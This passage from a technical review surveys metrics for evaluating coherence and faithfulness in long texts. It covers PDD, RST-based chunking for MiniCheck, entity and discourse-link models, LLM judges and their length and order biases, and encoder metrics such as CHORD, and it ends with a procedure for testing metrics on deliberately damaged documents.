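Suppose a reference has eight sentences. In the first half, three report the main event and one reports a consequence. In the second half, one reports the main event and three report consequences. The candidate has the two halves swapped. With two bins, each bin contributes 0.75 log 3 − 0.25 log 3, so PDD is about 0.55. With one bin, PDD is 0 because both versions contain four sentences of each kind. Using more bins makes PDD more sensitive to order and less tolerant of local variation.

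The formula works for texts of any length, but it uses only the labels. An article could therefore get a perfect score even if its first half reported a fire and its second half reported the consequences of an election.

To test PDD, the researchers had people choose the more coherent of two versions of a text, one shuffled completely and the other only within sections. They measured agreement between people and metrics with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

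| Metric | News | Long answers to questions | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| PDD | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With only 50 pairs for each kind of text, the differences between PDD and BERTScore are too small to matter. The test also suits PDD, which largely ignores shuffling within a section. Liu and colleagues think BERTScore did well because both versions came from the same original, and it could pick the closer one. They expect PDD to have an advantage when the candidate and reference are different articles of the same genre, but they didn't test this against human judgements. The news articles are also short, averaging 14.6 sentences.

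*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) uses RST trees to check whether a summary is true to a long source. Existing checkers usually cut the source into fixed-size chunks, score each summary sentence against the chunks, and take the average or the lowest score. Fixed-size chunks can separate passages that belong together, so Zhong and Litman run an RST parser on the source and cut it at the highest joins in the tree.

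They also parse the summary and adjust each sentence's score sᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1:

f(sᵢ) = sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ),

where xᵢ measures how central the sentence is in the tree and x̄ is the average for the summary. If x̄ is 0.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.75 for a minor sentence with xᵢ = 0.2 and 0.86 for a central one with xᵢ = 0.8. A further step lowers the scores of sentences with more complex trees. The adjustments reflect an analysis of 3,138 summary sentences, in which errors were more common in less central sentences. The link with complexity is weaker. Depending on the type of error, between 63% and 89% of the faulty sentences had trees of more than one unit, compared with 69% of the sentences without errors.

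The next table shows how adding these steps affected MiniCheck, a fact-checking model applied to one summary sentence at a time. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of faithful and unfaithful summaries.

| Source text | MiniCheck | With RST chunks | With RST chunks and adjusted scores | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 78.7 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 67.8 |
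| Government reports | 83.2 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Groups of news articles | 57.7 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 51.1 |
| Average of five kinds | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 67.5 |

The method produced a large gain on scientific articles, which average about 4,400 words, but made results worse on groups of news articles, where the parser failed on the combined text and the researchers had to parse each article separately. On average, it made almost no difference. It can detect a statement that conflicts with the source, but it doesn't check whether the summary's own sentences follow from one another.

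The model in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* does judge coherence directly. One program finds nouns and repeated mentions of the same thing, and another labels the PDTB relations between neighbouring sentences, so that both kinds of information can link sentences. The model receives a vector for each sentence and each link, plus the positions of the sentences each link joins. In Mara's story, for example, a causal link joins sentences 1 and 2, and the word "bank" joins sentences 3 and 4. Any two sentence vectors can exchange information, but a link's vector can exchange it only with the vectors of the sentences it joins.

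Wei Liu and Michael Strube tested this design with RoBERTa-base. They also gave Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter decoder model, a written description of the same links. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model correctly placed at one of three levels.

| Model | Emails, posts and reviews | GPT-3 stories | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, text only | 60.1 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
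| RoBERTa-base, with links | 63.2 | 66.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama without training on the task, text only | 40.9 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama without training on the task, with links | 46.9 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama fine-tuned, text only | 59.0 | 65.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama fine-tuned, with links | 61.3 | 67.3 | 78.4 |

The links helped every model, although the essay labels are overall grades, not ratings of coherence. They also helped on texts from a new source. A version of the design that used Llama's vectors instead of RoBERTa's, trained only on emails from the company Enron, scored 53.8% on the other emails, posts and reviews, compared with 47.5% without links.

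Long texts would be harder for this design. The labelled relations join only neighbouring sentences, so the only explicit links between distant sentences are repeated mentions. In the 100-sentence story, "bank" would link the refusal in sentence 5 to the repaid loan in sentence 80, and that link alone would make the contradictory story look well connected.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can read a whole report and score it according to written instructions. On short texts, such judges agree moderately well with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two of them with the median expert rating on 320 summaries from SummEval. On coherence, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for Gemma-3 and 0.59 for Qwen-3.5. Even on these short texts, both values are below the ceiling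 set by how well the experts agree with one another.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LongJudgeBench, the broadest test of LLM judges on long texts. It has expert judgements on 1,966 texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges were right 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for choosing between two texts at random. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference to compare against, reached 67%.

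In the part closest to coherence, judges rank scientific surveys, averaging almost 29,000 tokens, by their structure. With only basic instructions, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both agreed with the experts on 71% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 42% and GPT-4o-mini on 23%. The benchmark also counts incorrect ties, refusals and inputs too long for the model as errors, so the lowest scores don't necessarily mean that a judge preferred badly organised surveys. Agreement also depended heavily on the instructions. Qwen3-Max rose to 82% when it had a reference, then dropped to 50% when it also had written criteria.

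Four of the stronger judges were generally less accurate on longer texts when judging the surveys, one set of research reports and long chains of reasoning. Their accuracy showed no such trend on medical reviews, and some judges were more accurate on longer pieces of creative writing.

A judge can also overrate a long answer that barely addresses the question. One answer about chemistry software ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The order of the texts can matter too. When two pieces of creative writing were shown in the opposite order, DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its first choice in 62% of pairs, compared with 11% for Kimi-K2.6. All these models are behind the strongest systems of late 2026, which may do better.

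Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, isolated the effect of length more cleanly by having judges list errors in the same translations, presented as short segments, whole documents and groups of five documents. These inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, including the source text. The judges listed far fewer of the errors when the inputs were longer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became less accurate at ranking translation systems.

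Domhan and Zhu suspect that models have seen few answers as long as a complete list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens on a typical document, but about 1,000 in total when given the same document in segments. Showing the model the whole document and asking about one sentence at a time largely solved the problem, though a judge working this way can't penalise a missing sentence. The researchers didn't test coherence errors specifically, and their longest inputs joined five unrelated documents, so there was no overall coherence to judge.

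Novels are too long for many judges to read at once. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected reader ratings for 600 novels averaging 121,000 tokens and compared three ways a judge can score them: score each chapter and average the scores, revise a running verdict after each chapter, or score a summary of the whole book. Chapter averages and summaries matched readers' ratings better than running verdicts did.

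Averaging chapter scores resembles averaging sentence scores, except that the judge also receives a summary of the plot so far. It could therefore detect that chapter 20 contradicts chapter 2, if the summary kept the relevant fact. The ratings can't show how often the judge catches such contradictions, because they measure how much readers liked a book, not how coherent it was.

Even in short stories, a contradiction often has little effect on a model's coherence rating. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, six models rated coherence from 1 to 7, and four of them lowered their average rating by less than one point when a story contradicted itself. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best, lowering its average from 6.47 to 4.61. Asking for a true or false answer instead didn't help. Some of the models with step-by-step reasoning also reported contradictions that weren't there.

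### Where encoders still have an advantage

A small encoder trained for a task can match a much larger model. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, roughly one-sixtieth the size of the Llama model Liu and Strube tested. On emails, posts and reviews, RoBERTa-base beat Llama by 19 points when Llama had no training on the task, and it stayed slightly ahead after Llama was fine-tuned.

Translation shows a similar pattern. Domhan and Zhu found that on short segments, CometKiwi-XXL, a very large encoder metric, ranked 86.9% of pairs of translation systems correctly. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with their sentence-by-sentence prompt. BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, reached 82.1%, and BERTScore 70.6%. Training on human judgements evidently matters a lot. But the comparison covers only short segments, and an encoder that matches an LLM judge on those may still miss links across a long document.

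Encoder scores are also easier to reproduce, because a fixed encoder gives a text practically the same score every time. Yang and Jin found that commercial models gave noticeably different scores to the same novel even at settings meant to remove randomness, so they averaged five runs.

The difference in computation grows with document length. Domhan and Zhu's prompt repeats the whole document for each sentence, so a document of 100 sentences needs 100 requests, although storing the repeated part saves much of the computation. Larger models also need more time and memory. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, a model with 27 billion parameters took 46.5 seconds and 54 gigabytes of memory to process 500 texts. A version with 0.8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger model's vectors, took 4.4 seconds and 4.5 gigabytes.

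That paper also shows what an encoder that takes little compute can miss. Its metric, CHORD, compares the vectors of a whole collection of texts with those of a human-written collection, so it can't grade a single text. The researchers damaged passages of 100 to 400 words and used harmless paraphrases as a control. They reported each change in score as a number of standard deviations, based on how much human-written collections normally differ from each other.

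| Metric | Contradiction | Cause and effect reversed | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older metric with BERT vectors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CHORD, 0.8 billion parameters | 43.3 | 16.3 | 2.5 |
| CHORD, 27 billion parameters | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

The BERT-based metric responded no more to a contradiction than to a paraphrase. When the researchers combined different vectors with different formulas, the choice of vectors mattered much more than the choice of formula. The results for DiscoScore had suggested that the formula mattered more, but that metric compares individual texts with references, so both findings can be right.

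The BERT-based metric nevertheless ranked eight versions of GPT-2 almost as people did when they judged which texts made sense. Its correlation with the human judgments was 0.93, compared with 0.98 for the largest version of CHORD.

### What to test before trusting an encoder metric

An encoder metric can correlate highly with human rankings and still fail to detect contradictions. Anyone who wants to use one on long texts should therefore first test it on damaged versions of good documents. These documents should be of the same kind and length as the texts to be graded, and longer than the encoder's window.

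| Change to a good document | Expected score | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase that keeps the meaning | About the same | The metric depends on exact wording |
| Final section taken from another document | Lower | The metric never reads the end, or reads it separately |
| Sections shuffled, each left intact | Lower | The metric uses only neighbouring sentences |
| Early fact changed so that a later sentence contradicts it | Lower | The metric doesn't compare distant sentences |
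| Sentences repeated as padding | Lower | The metric rewards length |

Some of these tests are easy to automate. *BabelJudge* (2026) provides simple rules for shuffling or repeating sentences, cutting off the end, altering numbers and removing names, and the rules work in many languages without changes. Contradictions need more care, and the pairs in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* are a good model because each version of the altered passage makes sense by itself.

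The amount of damage matters too. In *LongEval* (2025), researchers replaced 10% to 90% of a text's sections with sections from other texts. A language-model judge's score for following the instructions fell from 88% to 52%, so a text made up mostly of replaced sections still received about half marks. A metric that detects such heavy damage may miss a single misplaced section, so it is better to test with just one first.

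For every document, the user should compare the drop in score caused by the damage with the drop caused by the paraphrase. If the two are similar, the metric is responding to change of any kind. If a metric needs a reference text, that text should be written independently of the test document. If the original serves as the reference, any damaged copy will score lower just because it differs. Someone should also read a sample of the damaged texts, since some documents still make sense with their sections in another order.

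The most informative test varies the distance between two contradictory sentences, from next to each other to well beyond the encoder's window. If the metric scores the version without the contradiction higher at short distances but does no better than chance at long ones, it measures only local coherence. The test needs a fair number of documents, because with 50, guessing has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and 60% accuracy could easily be luck. With 200, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.
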